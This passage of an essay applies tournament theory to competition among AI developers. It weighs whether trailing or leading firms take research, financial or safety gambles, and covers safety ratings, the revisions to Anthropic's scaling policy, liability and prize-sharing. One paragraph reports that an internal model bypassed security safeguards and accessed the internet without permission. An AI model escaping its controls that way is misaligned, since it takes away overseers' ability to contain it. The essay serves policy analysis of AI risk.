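Winner-take-all prizes encourage the boldest gambles. The AI market is not currently winner-take-all, because several companies sell models and a company can earn money without having the best one. This should make trailing companies less willing to take a gamble with poor odds.

Some people expect winning to matter more in the future than it does now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, and quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also mentions the opposing view that espionage would soon erase any advantage. The paper is about states, and a company that won such a race might have to give up much of the gain to its government. But contestants respond to the prize they expect, so an executive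 who believes in a single decisive prize has reason to make bold research and financial bets now, even if today's market pays runners-up well.

The competition between AI developers has no agreed finish line. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists.

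One possible finish line is the point at which AI can do the work of AI researchers. The first company to get there could use its models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, and its lead might then grow quickly. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines this point. It is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

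A trailing company therefore cannot save its gamble for the end, as a hockey coach can. If it thinks the leader could finish at any time, it should gamble now, like the follower in Liu's race. If it expects decades of competition, it can catch up slowly. The case for gambling early grows stronger as more people come to expect AGI soon.

### What companies can see and copy

Contestants can respond to their rank only if they know it. Anyone can test released models, but companies also have unreleased ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In its policy, Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in the lead.

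So a company usually knows whether it is near the front, but not always whether it is first. Any company near the front, including the leader, may suspect that a rival has something better it hasn't released, and behave as if it were behind. This uncertainty makes little difference to a company that is clearly far behind.

The companies use broadly similar methods. Deep learning, in which more data and computing power steadily improve performance, has dominated the field for at least a decade. Companies that rely on it tend to progress or stall together, which gives a laggard a reason to try something else. Because their methods are similar, a leader can also often copy a rival's improvement with its existing staff and equipment.

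Copying protects a leading AI company less well than it protects the leader of a sailing race. A crew can see its rival turn, but AI companies keep their training methods secret, so a leader may learn of a rival's research bet only after it has succeeded. The leader can then catch up by copying if the race continues for another year, but not if the bet has already taken the laggard over a finish line. The similarity of the companies' methods therefore discourages research bets more in a long race than in one that is about to end.

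### Who survives and who pays

A company that can stay in business without winning has something to lose from a failed gamble. Google, Meta and Alibaba can support their AI work with income from other businesses, so they are poor examples of gambling for resurrection. The theory better fits a company whose funding depends on investors' hopes for its next model. Its managers may have little to lose, like a fund manager who expects to be dismissed.

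When a research bet fails, the company and its investors bear most of the loss. A failed financial bet may also hurt lenders and suppliers. Weaker precautions can harm people who have no connection with the company. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Damages would make the developer bear part of such a loss, but no court could impose them after a large enough catastrophe.

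When harm falls on outsiders, every company has reason to take less care than the public would want, but a laggard has no more reason on this account than a leader. This condition therefore makes gambling with safety more likely in general but does not support the prediction about rank.

### Safety ratings by company

For the index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The highest possible score was 4.3.

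| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | no |

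Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and the three highest safety scores. If safety were unrelated to capability, these three companies would have the three highest safety scores one time in 84.

The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that falling behind makes companies careless. Leading companies have more money to spend on safety, and their models need more safety work. The reviewers also rewarded openness, since ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. A company that tested its models thoroughly but disclosed little could therefore get a poor grade.

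A better test would follow each company as its capability rank changed, the way Genakos and Pagliero followed weightlifters. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety ranking between the two editions and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but two changes are too few to reveal a pattern. The nine companies are also not independent cases, because they copy one another and several share the same national laws.

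### Promises that depend on rivals

High grades do not mean the leaders are becoming more careful. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors do.

In the old version of its policy, for example, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it separated the measures it will take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

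Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. It contains two promises to delay, both limited to models that can automate AI research on the scale described above:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
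- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But its firmest promise applies when it has a large lead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is also when the leader is most careful.

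Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it says this has not happened yet. Anthropic therefore made the change because of what it expects its competitors to do, not because of a particular release by one of them.

Critics describe it more harshly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think the company broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post expressing its author's personal views, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Both points can be right, since a promise is still weaker once the company has used its escape clause. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, goes further. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute,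 he claims that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy could permit such a release but does not commit the company to one.

### Restraint near the front

Companies near the front have also held back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software weaknesses, affecting almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50.

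In September OpenAI delayed the training of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows its developers' intentions and human values).

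These decisions fit the prediction that leaders play safe, but they have other explanations. A company can withhold a dangerous model only if it has one, so the Mythos case is poor evidence of what a laggard would have done with the same model. A restricted release may also advertise how powerful a model is. OpenAI acted after a security failure, when carrying on could have led to a worse one.

Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But the company had just gone public, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Control of the US Congress was also about to change, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Concern about its reputation or future regulation could have led Anthropic to the same decision.

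A six-week delay is a large setback if the race is as close as Amodei believes, because it would use up about half of a three-month lead. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, although we cannot tell from one day's trading what they liked about the news.

The government has also held models back. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, within days of its public release. Someone who knew only that the model was unavailable could have wrongly concluded that the leading developer was being cautious.

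Three decisions by two companies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They are also a biased sample, because a pause by a company far behind would attract little attention.

### Whether laggards or leaders are the greater worry

The safety ratings offer some support for the view that laggards will cut corners. A trailing company has less reputation to protect and fewer assets to lose in a lawsuit. If it reaches the leader's present level of capability a few months later without the leader's safeguards, the leader's caution will only have delayed the danger. Anthropic justifies changing its policy with a similar argument.

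Others worry more about the race among the leaders, because they usually have the most capable models and their mistakes could do the most damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards safer practices. For example, he says that other companies become more interested in a safety practice after job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this effect is real but thinks the harm outweighs it, because Anthropic also draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence. The evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

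Regulation may affect a company's safety practices more than its rank among competitors does. The reviewers attribute the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation, and five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But Mistral came last in the ratings although it is based in the European Union, which the reviewers consider a leader in regulating AI safety.

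The two sides rely partly on different evidence. The leaders get better ratings for how careful they are now, but they have weakened their safety promises. Laggards had less to weaken, since DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework. On balance, the race among the leaders seems the better-supported concern for safety precautions, because those companies are close enough for a few weeks to matter. The case for expecting laggards to gamble is stronger for research bets than for safety precautions.

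### Sharing the prize

Dividing the prize between winner and loser makes winning less important, but a trailing contestant should still take a free gamble, however small the difference between the prizes. Sharing the prize discourages gambles that cost money. In the earlier example, a $100 gamble raised the chance of winning $1,000 by at most 16 percentage points, which was worth about $160. If the winner received $800 and the loser $200, the same improvement would be worth only about $97, so nobody should buy the gamble.

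Weaker precautions have a downside for a company too, because it bears part of the danger when it skips tests. If companies shared the gains from winning, each would also mind a rival's victory less, which leads to more safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

But a prize for losing may attract more contestants, and having more firms can make the race faster and less safe. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who modelled this effect, favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Such policies would need another way to stop the remaining firms from abusing their power.

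No sponsor sets the prizes in AI, but a limit on capability could make coming first worth less. If every company had to stop at the same level, those that reached it later could offer much the same product as the first. On the day that Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

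### Hiding or publishing rank

Trailing finance professionals took more risk when Kirchler and colleagues showed them a ranking, so publicizing capability rankings less might lead trailing AI companies to take less risk. But a company that cannot see its rivals' progress may wrongly believe it is behind, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, secrecy is safer only when small differences in capability usually decide the race.

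Publishing *safety* rankings creates a second contest, which careful companies can win. The Future of Life Institute hopes that the reputational pressure will offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. So far the effect looks limited, since four of the rated companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was publishing its grades.

Giving several companies the same lowest grade may also encourage risk-taking. In the model of Fang and colleagues, penalising only last place reduces risk-taking, but penalising the bottom two equally can increase it. Three AI companies already share an F. If reputation works in the same way, a further lapse would do any of them little harm, and more grades at the bottom of the scale might do more good than another at the top.

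Reliable information about safety could also make existing promises take effect. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence about their precautions. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could provide that evidence without revealing which company is ahead.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others, so a failed gamble no longer costs it the same amount however badly it ends. The effect depends on how much the company can pay. Suppose that skipping a test saves $200 million and creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A company with assets of $100 billion has an expected loss of $500 million from skipping the test, so it is better off running it. A company with assets of $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected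 loss is only $50 million and it gains by skipping the test.

Liability may therefore restrain a rich leader more than a poor laggard. Compulsory insurance would reduce the difference, because the insurer could charge the laggard for the risk before any accident happened.

Amodei wants both regulation and continued liability for AI companies that cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. One weakness of liability is that courts may judge reasonable care by what other companies do. In that case, if every company shortened its tests, the legal standard would fall too.

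Liability would do little to discourage research bets and financial bets, because these mostly risk the money of people who chose to invest. That may be an advantage, since a bold research bet can benefit the public even when it is a bad one for the company.

### A larger lead for the front runner

A larger lead gives the front runner time to be careful, but some ways of extending a lead add risk. A company that tries to extend its lead by working faster takes more risk now in the hope of taking less later. Export controls can instead extend the American lead by making it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips.

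The lead must also be long enough to complete the necessary safety work. If that work took three years, a 12-month lead would cover a third of it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also supports coordination with China, but is more confident that careful companies can make the risks very small. Tournament theory cannot settle their main disagreement, which is about how hard the safety problem is.

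A larger lead also changes the trailing company's choices. Skipping a month of tests barely helps a company that is nine months behind, but a risky research project may be its only chance of catching up. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a trailing state that greatly fears defeat may also use a technology before it understands the dangers.

A leader also does not have to use its lead to work on safety. It could use its best model to build the next one and pull further ahead. Amodei suggests making companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much stronger model to build its successor, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A wait that applied to every company would slow the growth of the leader's advantage and so make laggards less desperate. But it would also keep the race close, and companies gain most from skipping tests when the race is close, so the rule would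 work only if someone could check that companies were obeying it.
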